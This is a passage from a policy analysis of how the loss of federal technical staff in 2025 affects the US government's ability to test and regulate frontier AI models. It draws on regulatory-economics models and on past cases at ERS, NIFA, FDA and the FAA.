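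Agencies had hired more than 150 people by late April 2024. Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* reports that the total had passed 200 by July, when the White House was aiming for at least 500 by the end of September 2025. OPM (2024) put the total at over 250 after a year. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) gives a higher projection of 750 hires by September 2025. Hiring was far short of both figures when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

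Assessing AI was only part of the hiring drive's purpose. Brookings lists testing models among the roles, alongside building them, managing projects, training other staff and working on legal questions. Bennett reports in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that the new hires used AI to look for ways to cut Social Security waiting times, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. Most of them seem to have been hired to help the government use AI, though some of the skills carry over to assessing it, because people who work with models see some of the ways they fail.

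Well over 100 of the 250 hires were probably still on probation, and so easy to dismiss, when mass firings began in February 2025. About 100 had joined after late April 2024, so they had less than a year of service. Some of the first 150 must also have been in their first year, and probation lasts up to three years in some agencies. Many of those on fixed terms were probably easy to dismiss too.

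Former officials told Bennett that most of them soon left. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in early 2025, fired hundreds of recent technology hires who were on probation or fixed terms. It also took over the US Digital Service, a White House technology team, and Musk closed 18F, an office that helped agencies build online services. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 AI experts, estimated in spring 2025 that about 10% of them, or some 25 people, were still in government.

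The 90% loss is an informed estimate from one person, Quirarte, who had resigned 23 days into the new administration and presumably knew some of the hires better than others. A year later, Brookings still found it unclear how many of the AI hires the government had lost simply because they were easy to remove. Several former officials agree that most of the group left, though some held fellowships that would have ended within a year or two anyway.

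These losses may have included staff at the NIST office that tests frontier models, then called the AI Safety Institute. Lawfare (2025) reported in February 2025 on plans to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, including institute staff.

The government soon wanted people with similar skills again. In April 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies to recruit people with experience designing and deploying AI systems. But the agencies advertised few such jobs. Brookings counted 318 listings that asked for AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time AI roles between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report, about 40% of the 2024 monthly rate.

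### Few new AI PhDs ever joined the government

Federal agencies were short of AI researchers long before 2025. The table shows where new PhDs went. The AI figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and the figures for computing as a whole come from the Computing Research Association, whose survey supplied the data for both.

| First job | New AI PhDs, US and Canada, 2024 | New computing PhDs, US, 2025 |
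|---|---|---|
| Industry | 288 (62.8%) | 935 (61.7%) |
| Academia | 145 (31.6%) | 488 (32.2%) |
| Government | 9 (2.0%) | 44 (2.9%) |
| Self-employed, unemployed or other | About 17 (3.7%) | 48 (3.2%) |

Nine was a high number for government. Stanford HAI's figures imply that it attracted two new AI PhDs in 2021, three in 2022 and seven in 2023. Not all of the 21 people over the four years will have joined US federal agencies, since the survey also covers Canada. The survey also misses some graduates. In the 2025 computing figures, universities did not know what had become of 578 of 2,093 new PhDs.

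The numbers are so low partly because of pay and partly because most federal jobs require citizenship. About half of the people who earned computer science doctorates in 2025 were not US residents, according to the Computing Research Association.

First jobs are an incomplete measure of the government's AI expertise, because some people join in mid-career, and physicists or statisticians can learn machine learning after their doctorates. Still, the government had few AI researchers. A small office could lose much of its knowledge of AI when two or three people left, and the usual number of graduates joining the government would not have replaced them quickly.

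### Is a doctorate the right thing to count?

Even if all these figures are right, the government may not have become worse at judging AI, partly because a doctorate is a poor proxy for AI skill. The government doesn't require one for its own data scientists. A federal posting on Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, asks for either a bachelor's degree in a relevant field or a mix of courses and experience. The lower of its two grades also requires a year of specialized work. An engineer without a doctorate who has spent three years training language models will usually be more useful to an evaluation team than someone who wrote a thesis on databases in 1998.

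The government may also have employed more PhDs than it needed. MeriTalk reports that Kupor has argued that reducing the cost of delivering services matters more than the number of employees. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, acknowledged "quite a bit of disruption" from the loss of technology staff, but told Nextgov/FCW in January 2026 that there had been no major system disruptions across the board. If agencies can lose more than 19,000 computing staff and keep nearly everything running, perhaps some of those jobs were unnecessary.

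Skeptics are largely right that a doctorate in computing is a poor guide to whether someone can assess AI. A doctorate in biology or chemistry is a much better guide, because people learn to judge laboratory procedures mainly by spending years in a laboratory. The loss of PhD-trained staff is therefore stronger evidence of a decline in the government's ability to grade AI models' answers on bioweapons tests than of a decline in its ability to run those tests.

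The argument that the government had too many PhDs is weaker. It could well be true of some offices, but neither the DRP nor the probationary firings were designed to find those offices. Akram (2026) argues in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left* that the cuts changed the government's expertise as well as its size, and the computing figures support this. The six departments and agencies that lost the most IT managers were all advertising IT jobs again by early 2026. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that the government had faced "persistent gaps in critical tech skills for years." Despite these gaps, the government could have had too many technical staff of the wrong kind, but then it would have needed to choose carefully who left.

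New recruits may not fill the gap in AI evaluation. The administration's Tech Force program for early-career technologists seems to focus more on modernizing old systems than on testing frontier models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

Barbaccia's evidence also has little bearing on AI oversight, because failures there can go unnoticed. When a payment system fails, people notice within days because their money doesn't arrive. If an evaluation team has no one left who can tell whether a model's virus protocol would work, it may still finish its report on time and conclude that the model is safe.

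## How does in-house expertise change what a regulator can do?

In-house expertise lets a regulator check what a company tells it. An AI developer knows which tests it ran, which it skipped and which results worried its staff, while the government starts with what the developer chooses to share. Economists call this gap information asymmetry, and in-house experts can reduce it but rarely eliminate it.

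Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, and an agency has the legal power to restrict the model. The agency has to notice the risk, get the right information, test the model and interpret the results. Then it has to choose a remedy, defend it in court and check that the company complies. At each step it can miss a real danger or restrict a safe model.

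### Noticing the risk and asking about it

The first sign of trouble may be small, such as a jump in a model's biology scores between two versions, or a safety report that leaves out a test the company ran on its previous model. Someone who runs such tests professionally would probably notice, but a generalist might miss both signs and be alarmed when a chatbot repeats encyclopedia facts about anthrax.

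Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments continuously measure AI systems, test whether deployed ones obey the rules, and set up early warning systems. Without such monitoring, they predicted, information asymmetries would widen, new systems would take officials by surprise, and lawmakers would respond with hurried, imprecise laws.

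*The Closing Window* (2026) goes further, calling for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, along with legal protection for whistleblowers, because a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It also acknowledges that research on how AI might cause such harm is at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Hiring more experts would not fix the benchmarks quickly, but experts would know that a reassuring score can be weak evidence that a model is safe.

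A power to demand documents doesn't help much if officials don't know what to ask for. A request for "all safety information" might bring in ten thousand pages and delay a harmless product by weeks. An engineer would ask for results from the version of the model without safeguards, the number of attempts the model had at each question, the tools it could use, and transcripts of the attempts that nearly worked.

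The quality of a company's evidence also depends on who will judge it. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai 2013) models a company that wants a favorable decision and chooses how much to spend on research, with more spending giving a more accurate answer. Tai suggests that if Congress approved drugs itself, a manufacturer might run trials just good enough to convince Congress, but FDA is harder to convince, so the manufacturer has to run better ones. The benefit in this model comes from the agency's higher standard, since Tai assumes that elected leaders could understand the trials equally well. In practice, though, an agency can hardly enforce a high standard if nobody there can tell a strong trial from a weak one.

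Nolan McCarty, a political scientist at Princeton, reached a gloomier result in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In his model, the agency can learn about a complex industry only by watching how a company regulates itself. The more complex the policy, the more the outcome favors the company. If the agency and the company want different things, the company puts less effort into regulating itself because it fears the agency will use the results against it.

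The two models differ on whether a demanding regulator gets better evidence, mainly because they start from different situations. In Tai's model, a drug company needs FDA's approval. AI developers usually don't need anyone's approval, so McCarty's model is probably the better guide to frontier AI. But an agency that can test AI models itself has a source of information that McCarty's regulator lacks.

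### Running a test and reading the result

Whether an agency tests a model itself or checks the company's tests, someone has to know how tests go wrong. A model may fail because its safeguards made it refuse, or because the testers gave it one attempt and no tools when a determined user would have had hundreds of attempts and a web browser. An official who concludes from such a failure that the model lacks the ability could miss a danger. An official could also make the opposite mistake and assume that a fluent answer about viruses is useful, an error a virologist would catch.

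Even a well-run test can give an unclear answer. In a hypothetical trial, 40 volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless version of the procedure. Nine of the 20 who get the model's help complete it, compared with five of the 20 who have only the internet. An official who wants to restrict the model could correctly report that it raised the success rate by 80%, while one who wants to leave it alone could correctly report that the difference was not statistically significant. The gap is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about -9 to 49 points, so the trial was too small to distinguish a useless model from a very dangerous one.

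A statistician would work out how large a second trial should be. A virologist might learn something from the first trial by looking at where people failed. If the unaided volunteers got stuck on a step that the model explained well, that would be worrying. If everyone who failed did so because of clumsy pipetting, better instructions may not help much. Without these two people, the agency is likely to decide by instinct or ask the company.

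### Choosing a remedy

Besides allowing or banning the model, the agency could require the company to give detailed virology answers only to verified researchers, or to delay release until its filters work. To choose, officials need to know whether the filters can work and how much legitimate research a restriction would block.

Agencies without that knowledge are likely to choose a simple approach. *Federal Hiring Dysfunction and the Self-Shrinking Skew* (2026) argues that hiring problems make tougher methods less feasible and keep agencies tied to deferential ones that take few resources. It also argues that staff shortages give opponents of tougher methods a plausible excuse. This explains excessive deference, but a total ban can also take few resources. In June 2026 the Commerce Department needed only a letter to restrict two of Anthropic's models. A narrow remedy usually takes more expertise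 than a ban or a promise from the company.

### Defending the decision and enforcing it

If the company sues, one question for the judges is what the law means, such as whether a statute about dangerous "products" covers a model that people use over the internet. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. It held that the doctrine violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). Judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means.

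An agency's view can still persuade courts. In *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court repeated the principle from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944) that the weight of an agency's judgment depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Jacobi and Mickel, in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law*, looked at lower court decisions from the first seven months after the ruling and found considerable support for agencies' readings. In September 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an energy regulator's reading that it had earlier accepted under *Chevron*. The court now called that reading the best view of the statute, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *D.C. Circuit Accepts FERC Regulatory Interpretation Previously Upheld under Chevron Step-Two* (2025). These early results don't suggest that agencies lose every close case.

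*Loper Bright* also left a large part of judicial review unchanged. *After Chevron* (Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, 2024) points out that *Chevron* applied only to ambiguous law. Whether the model helps amateurs grow viruses is a question of fact, on which the agency's technical record still carries a lot of weight. Courts ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and explained its choice, and they can strike down a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar, 2025) argues that an agency that skips a legally required analysis for lack of staff would probably lose on this ground. In the virus case, a decision supported by the trial data, a virologist's interpretation and the reasons for rejecting a milder remedy would be much more likely to survive review than one supported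 by a short memo based on a news story.

Technical staff can therefore do a lot to help an agency defend a finding that a model is dangerous, but little to help one that has exceeded its authority under an old statute. Export controls are a partial exception because Congress exempted them from most review under the Administrative Procedure Act. This makes a thin record less of a legal risk, but it also makes a court less likely to catch a mistake.

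After the lawsuit, somebody has to check that the company is complying. Suppose the company reports that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. An engineer would ask who wrote the requests, try rewording them, and test again after each update to the model. Without such checks, the filter could stop working unnoticed. The agency could also leave a restriction in place for years because nobody on its staff can confirm that the danger has passed. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that institutions took more risks when supervision weakened, even though the rules stayed the same.

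### Why legislators give weak agencies less power

The agency in this example already has the power to restrict a model. Congress decides whether to grant such powers, and it may hesitate if it expects the agency to do the job badly. The political scientists John Huber and Nolan McCarty modeled this problem in *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004). Their companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, defines capacity as the likelihood that officials' actions produce the results they intended.

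In the chapter's version of the model, a legislature and a president agree on a law that sets a range of permitted policies. An official then aims for a particular policy but misses by a random amount of up to Ω in either direction, where a large Ω means low capacity.

Low capacity makes a new law less attractive in two ways. The first is the harm done by mistakes, which Huber and McCarty call the efficiency effect. They assume that each person's loss grows with the square of the distance between the policy that person wants and the actual policy. Random errors then add Ω²/6 to the expected loss, where Ω is the largest possible error, so doubling Ω quadruples the added loss.

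The other, the compliance effect, is that less competent officials have less reason to try to obey the law. Suppose an official would prefer a policy that the law forbids. A competent official who pursues it will almost certainly break the law and risk a penalty, but will be safe if they aim for a permitted policy. An official who makes large errors might break the law either way, so trying to obey it brings less protection.

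If the expected penalty is fairly small, the furthest any law can move the official from their own preferred policy is

γδ / [2(1 − β − γ)Ω]

Here δ is the penalty and β is the chance that the president imposes a policy directly. In the model, γ is both the chance that the legislature catches a violation and the chance that the legislature gets its preferred policy by other means. Doubling Ω halves the distance. Legislators can write a looser law that the official is more likely to follow, but then they get less of what they wanted, and some laws stop being worth passing.

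A law requiring a license only for models that substantially help with bioweapons is much less useful if the agency enforcing it can't tell which models those are. Members of Congress who expect the agency to block safe models and approve dangerous ones might reasonably prefer no law at all.

The 2004 article adds that governments with low capacity can stay that way, because their politicians have little incentive to improve either the bureaucracy or the courts. The United States has a capable government by international standards, so this is more likely to happen in individual agencies than in the government as a whole.

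The model assumes that officials and politicians know equally well which policies work, so it describes AI policies that are poorly carried out better than ones based on misread evidence. Nor can it explain on its own why Congress has passed no licensing law for frontier models, because Congress also hadn't passed one before 2025, when agencies had more experts.

Bednar (2025) provides some of the best evidence that capacity matters in practice. The study covers 5,161 rulemakings that 152 agencies began during the first terms of George W. Bush, Obama and Trump. Agencies finished about 64% of them before the term ended, on average about ten months after publishing the proposal. Bednar found that low-capacity agencies were less likely to finish, even when the president had a lot of control over them, and that capacity mattered more than control. Presidents who want to repeal rules face the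 same problem because repeals follow the same procedure.

Bednar (2023), in *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021*, measured each agency's capacity before the president took office, so a president's decision to build up a favored agency can't explain the result. But the scores are a rough guide to technical skill. They are based on the number of policymaking staff, their share of the workforce, their pay, their length of service and the proportion with a college education, so an agency could score well without employing anyone who understands machine learning. A finished rule can also be a bad one. In Trump's first term, agencies finished 68% of their rulemakings, a higher share than under Bush or Obama, but they had a low success rate in court.

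### Who acquires expertise, and who stays

Some expertise is useful mainly inside the government. An official who spends three years learning how companies present test results to an agency, and how to turn a finding into a legal order, will find that knowledge less useful in another job. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, argue that people will not develop this expertise if they expect to lose their jobs or have no say in policy.

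Their model divides officials into "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who care only about pay and other material rewards. Job security gives officials time to benefit from what they learn, and discretion over policy gives zealots a reason to learn it. Zealots become experts and stay when both are present, but if either is missing, no official develops expertise or seeks a long career. Slackers never become experts in this model, so a legislature can't get experts who have no agenda of their own.

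If Gailmard and Patty are right, the weaker job protections that federal employees have had since 2025 could reduce expertise even among those who stayed. The effect is probably smaller for machine learning engineers, whose skills are valuable almost anywhere, than for specialists in regulation. But Gailmard and Patty's result still holds if a skill loses only some of its value when the official leaves.

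Presidential interference can also change who stays at an agency. In a model by the Princeton political scientist Charles Cameron and a co-author, presidents who make policy from the White House discourage officials who care about policy. Moderates are the most likely to quit, while people with more extreme views wait for the next president. If opposed presidents keep alternating in office, agencies end up with extremists and slackers. This is a prediction about long-run turnover, and nobody has shown that it describes the scientists who left in 2025.

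In a model by Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), pay and promotion can offset some of these problems. But the right policy depends heavily on whether the private sector values what officials learn. It clearly does in AI, so an agency will probably lose its model testers if it pays and promotes them like staff whose expertise is worth less to private employers, such as specialists in grazing permits.

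### Buying expertise takes expertise

An agency that can't hire a virologist could pay a contractor to test whether an AI model helps people grow a virus, but it would still need someone who knows enough to write the contract. If the contract asks only for "a biosecurity evaluation," one bidder might offer 500 multiple-choice questions for a low price and another might offer a laboratory trial for fifty times as much. An official who can't tell the difference will tend to choose the questions because they're cheaper. The results could show that the model can answer biology questions, but not whether it helps anyone grow a virus.

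The agency faces the same difficulty when the report arrives. Its staff have to notice if the contractor tested an outdated version of the model or drew a stronger conclusion than its data support. If the contractor also works for AI developers, they have to judge whether that affected the result. A second contractor could review the first, but the agency would then have to decide which to believe. A few good in-house experts allow an agency to use a great deal of outside help, but an agency with none has to take the contractor's work on trust.

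### Captured and overcautious experts

Experts can make an agency worse if they serve the interests of the industry they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. AI oversight seems especially prone to this because many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for one of a few developers or might like to. An official who hopes for a job at a company may not want to call its model dangerous.

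Experts may also have strong views of their own. *Personnel is Policy*, which links data on federal rules to personnel and voter registration records, reports that rules take longer when the politics of the official overseeing them differ from the president's. Those rules also draw more negative public comments and more lawsuits. An administration may therefore have reason to distrust its experts.

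Regulators can also be too cautious. An official who approves a harmful AI model may face a congressional hearing, while few people will hear about a useful one that came out a year late. Experts may feel this pressure more than generalists because they can always think of another test. In Tai's model, a company will pay for only so much research to win approval. If the agency demands more than that, the company does none, and the agency learns less than it would have with a lower standard.

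These are better reasons to control how an agency uses its experts than to do without them. An agency with no experts depends on developers to describe their own models, which gives developers much of the influence they would gain by capturing the agency. It may also restrict too many models if its officials can't tell which ones are dangerous. Tai suggests that ethics rules for officials may reduce capture more than requiring agencies to publish more information. An agency could also hire from universities and the national laboratories, not just AI companies.

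### Expertise without authority

If the agency had no power to restrict the model, the virologist could write an accurate report and the developer could still disagree and release the model on schedule. Bednar separates capacity from performance because an agency can be capable of a task that the law doesn't let it do. Many agencies, for instance, employ experienced litigators, but with some exceptions only the Justice Department may represent those agencies in court.

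Advice can matter even without legal force. A developer may fix a problem that testers point out, especially if the fix is cheap and ignoring the problem could cause a scandal. Another agency with stronger powers may also act on the finding. But either can ignore the advice, and both are least likely to act on it when a restriction would cost the developer a lot of money, which is when the government most needs the power to impose one.

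Experts also need someone in charge who can act on what they find. In *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2026) asked federal executives to rate agencies they work with closely. Agencies with vacant Senate-confirmed posts got lower ratings. This is a correlation, and it concerns leaders rather than technical staff, but it is another reason not to blame every bad decision about AI on a shortage of scientists.

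## What happened when agencies lost experts before?

US agencies have lost, gained or lacked experts before, and a few of these episodes are well documented, though none involved AI. In the clearest case, more than half the staff of two research agencies left because of an office move in 2019, while the agencies' duties stayed the same. FDA, by contrast, hired many more experts to review drugs. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the best-known example of a regulator approving a product it did not understand, though a shortage of specialists was only one of the reasons.

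### Two research agencies move to Kansas City

In June 2019 Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue announced that most jobs at two of his department's agencies, the Economic Research Service (ERS) and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), would move from Washington to the Kansas City region. ERS employs mostly economists, who write about subjects such as trade, nutrition and the rural economy. NIFA awards about $2 billion a year to states, universities and other institutions. Staff at both agencies had about four months to decide whether to move, according to GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022).

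More than half of them left instead. In September 2018 ERS had 273 permanent full-time staff and NIFA had 288. By July 2020 each had about 150, even after some hiring. The department had predicted in briefing documents that ERS would lose 65% to 75% of its staff if it left the Washington area. Yet the economic analysis behind the move, which GAO reviewed separately, was based on the assumption that nobody would quit. It estimated that the move would save taxpayers more than $300 million over 15 years.

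The case comes close to a natural experiment because the department did not choose who left. Employees weighed their families, homes and spouses' careers, which have little to do with how good they were at their jobs. The agencies' legal duties also stayed the same, so a change in the agencies' output is more likely to reflect the loss of staff.

At ERS, output fell about as much as headcount. The number of journal articles and research reports halved between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2020, according to Government Executive (2023). NIFA slowed much less. For proposals due in fiscal 2019, the median competitive grant took 235 days to process and fund, about 15% longer than the 205 days of the year before.

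The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. Processing a grant follows set steps, and NIFA could borrow budget staff from another part of the department. Borrowing someone to finish an economist's half-written study is much harder. Judging whether an AI model's virus protocol would work is closer to the economist's job.

Losing a few key staff could delay even routine work. NIFA lost seven of the eight people in its budget office in fiscal 2019. The agency makes annual payments that support research at the land-grant universities. In earlier years, at least a third of these grants had received some money by the end of March, but in 2020 none had. NIFA hired seven replacements between September 2019 and March 2020, and the money went out about two months late.

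The Economic Research Service (ERS) kept up its regular outlook reports on farm markets because a statute requires them. Managers put those reports ahead of all other work, so the cuts fell on discretionary research. If an agency short of AI experts did the same, it would drop voluntary model testing early.

The pandemic makes the effects of the move harder to isolate, since it began about six months later. But ERS's output started falling in fiscal 2019, before the pandemic, and its officials blamed the loss of staff. GAO's evidence is also limited because it compared each agency with its own past, not with similar agencies that stayed in Washington. For journal articles, it had only one reliable year of data from before the move was under way.

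Both agencies recovered faster than many people expected. By September 2021, two years after the move, ERS was publishing about as many research reports as before and employed 168 economists, three more than in 2018. NIFA processed the next round of competitive grants faster than any of the previous five. KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence* describes an earlier point in the recovery, when both agencies were still critically understaffed and some farmers had less confidence in their work.

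Experience did not come back as quickly. Before the move, more than 80% of the staff at each agency had worked there for over two years. In September 2021, only 34% of ERS staff and 21% of NIFA staff had. GAO counted reports and days but did not assess quality, so its figures can't show whether the new economists' work was as good as their predecessors'.

The recovery also depended on a willingness to hire. ERS and NIFA needed a few hundred people between them, and from 2021 they could offer some recruits fully remote jobs. Officials told GAO that hiring was slow at first partly because so many managers had left. The agencies that shrank in 2025 faced the same problem under a hiring freeze, and many had far more jobs to fill.

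### More reviewers, faster drug approvals

In the late 1980s, FDA typically took more than two and a half years to review a new drug. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which required companies to pay a fee when they applied for approval. FDA spent the fees on drug reviews and agreed to deadlines in return. Grabowski and Wang explain in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* that the agency aimed to finish 90% of priority reviews within six months and 90% of other reviews within 12 months, which was later shortened to 10.

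The FDA reviewed drugs much faster when it had more staff. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff. The amount of money seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or industry. Grabowski and Wang describe an analysis by Berndt and colleagues, which found that review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 in 2002 and credited about two-thirds of the drop to the 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees. Review times had already been falling before the law passed.

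The estimate of 3.3 months per 100 reviewers can't apply at every staffing level. GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* shows that FDA's staff for human drugs grew from 2,996 full-time-equivalent employees in fiscal 2008 to 7,542 in fiscal 2024. At 3.3 months per 100 employees, that growth would have shortened reviews by about 150 months, which is impossible. The first extra reviewers clear a backlog, while later ones do more work on each application or work on something else. Losing 100 reviewers from today's FDA would probably delay drugs by much less than 3.3 months.

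### Did faster reviews make drugs less safe?

The 1992 law could have made drugs safer, because extra reviewers can check more in a given month, or more dangerous, because a deadline gives them less time. The studies disagree about which effect was larger.

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, found more reports of serious side effects for drugs with faster reviews, after adjusting for how many people took each drug, how novel it was and several other factors. Grabowski and Wang made many of the same adjustments and found no link with review time. Olson studied drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, while Grabowski and Wang studied drugs that reached the market between 1992 and 2002, so the samples only partly overlap. Grabowski and Wang used voluntary reports, mostly from doctors and other health workers, and many side effects never get reported.

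Carpenter and two colleagues later studied drugs that FDA approved just before a deadline. In their corrected figures, 15% of 88 such drugs later got FDA's strongest safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed cases can change the result. The original version put the rates at 14% and 3%, but FDA found errors in it. Carpenter's group argued that FDA could work just as fast with less risk if it relied "more on staffing and less on deadlines," as quoted in Psychiatric Times.

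Even if hurried reviews did let through some harmful drugs, slow reviews may have led to more deaths. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that faster access to drugs under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper bound for the years lost to drugs that FDA later withdrew is about 56,000. The gains are economic benefits converted into years of life, so they depend on how one values both, but the gap is wide. An estimate of the harm from a shortage of experts should therefore include delays to useful products as well as the approval of dangerous ones.

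Much of the harm from slower drug reviews builds up gradually and is hard to notice, because it consists of drugs that companies never develop. The Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes to Funding for the NIH and Changes in the FDA's Review Times* (2025) modeled a permanent nine-month increase in review times. In the first year, the FDA would approve only about three months' worth of drugs. Approvals would then return almost to normal, but higher development costs would discourage companies from starting some projects. Out of roughly 440 new drugs per decade, the country would lose about three in the first decade and ten, or about 2%, in the second.

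FDA's record in 2025 is a first, weak test of what happens when staff leave. In March 2025, its parent department proposed cutting about 3,500 full-time jobs. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that its drug center still met its deadlines for 44 of the 46 novel drugs it approved that year. That count leaves out drugs it had not approved by December, including any that were running late. Financial analysts found that missed deadlines rose to 11% from a usual rate of about 4%, according to PharmaVoice. Their 11% is probably higher than the share in FDA's report because they counted more kinds of application.

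We can't tell much about safety from either figure. A short-staffed agency with a fixed deadline can miss it or check less, and only a missed deadline is immediately visible. If reviewers overlooked more in 2025, the evidence may take years to accumulate. It's also unclear how many reviewers left, because details of the cuts were still not public in December 2025, according to GAO.

Tobacco is a better guide than new medicines to what a staff shortage does when products are already on sale. GAO, citing the health department's inspector general, reports that FDA struggled to hire and keep staff to process tobacco applications. In October 2022, more than 50,000 tobacco products were still on the market while their makers waited for a decision. New medicines can't be sold until FDA approves them, so patients wait when it falls behind. Frontier models are more like the tobacco products, because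 developers don't need approval to release them.

### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first version of Boeing's 737 MAX on March 8, 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157, and regulators grounded the model, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have.

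The FAA had delegated much of the checking of the design to a unit inside Boeing, where company employees could approve parts of it on the agency's behalf.

After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with NASA and foreign aviation regulators, which published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the plane's new design and wrote that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS, and that one of the panel's main recommendations dealt with a lack of technical staff.

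The panel also criticized the delegation of FAA work to Boeing, which was in effect auditing its own design, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. The panel found that Boeing employees who held FAA authority faced "undue pressures" from the company. Boeing also failed to brief regulators adequately about the system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

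Congress's main inquiry focused more on Boeing's conduct and the FAA's management. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA." Democratic majority staff wrote the report. It also found that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

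With more engineers, the FAA might have noticed what Boeing had left out, but they would have made little difference where managers were prepared to overrule them. Nobody can divide the blame precisely, partly because the causes reinforced each other. The FAA delegated work because it had too few specialists, and those specialists knew little about MCAS because the agency had delegated so much of the work. A government that relies on AI developers' own tests could also end up knowing little about the systems it oversees, even if it dismisses no one.

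The inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX describe a long-standing shortage of experts at the FAA, an agency many foreign regulators trusted, rather than a sudden loss. The case is good evidence that a regulator can approve a dangerous product it doesn't understand, but it can't show how many experts an agency can lose before this happens.

### Smaller losses, and an office that closed

The first Trump administration also lost scientists, though far fewer than the second. The best-known account is a March 2021 report by the House Science Committee's Democratic majority staff. It covers staffing at seven science agencies since 2009, so its figures include most of the Obama years. *Federal 'Brain Drain' Examined by Science Committee* (Peterson, 2021) notes that the report found significant "brain drain" at some of the agencies over the decade, while others grew despite political pressure. The Democratic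 staff had a political reason to emphasize the losses, which makes the growth they found at other agencies more credible.

In 2021, Andrew Rosenberg of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, gave the same committee a narrower count. He testified that five of the seven agencies his colleagues studied had together lost more than 1,000 scientific staff from 2016 to 2020. The Environmental Protection Agency lost most of these, more than 670, or nearly 6%. Its losses included over 550 environmental protection specialists, who run air and water programs and track violations. That was a quarter of the agency's specialists in that job.

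Neither count measures how the losses affected the agencies' decisions. A decision that angered scientists in those years may have reflected what the administration wanted rather than a lack of advice from its staff. The figures are more useful for comparing the size of the losses. The Environmental Protection Agency lost well under half as much over four years as NIST or DOE lost in 2025 alone.

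Congress went further in 1995, when it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment. The office had fewer than 200 permanent staff and a budget of a little over $20 million a year, and it wrote long reports for congressional committees on subjects from missile defense to genetics. Its critics thought it was slow and said Congress could get the same advice elsewhere. Congress still had GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies. GAO began experimenting with technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Nobody has shown that laws got worse in between, and it would be hard to show, because we can't observe what laws Congress would have passed if it had kept the office.

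### How soon harm appears

The cases differ in how long it took for anyone to see a problem.

| Case | Shortage of expertise | When problems became visible | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERS and NIFA | More than half of staff left | Within a year | About two years for output, longer for experience |
| FDA drug review before 1992 | Too few reviewers | At once for delays, years for side effects | About a decade to cut review times by ten months |
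| FAA and the 737 MAX | Too few specialists on a new design | 19 months after approval | Not measured |
| Science agencies, 2017–2020 | Nearly 6% at the Environmental Protection Agency | Effects not measured | Not measured |
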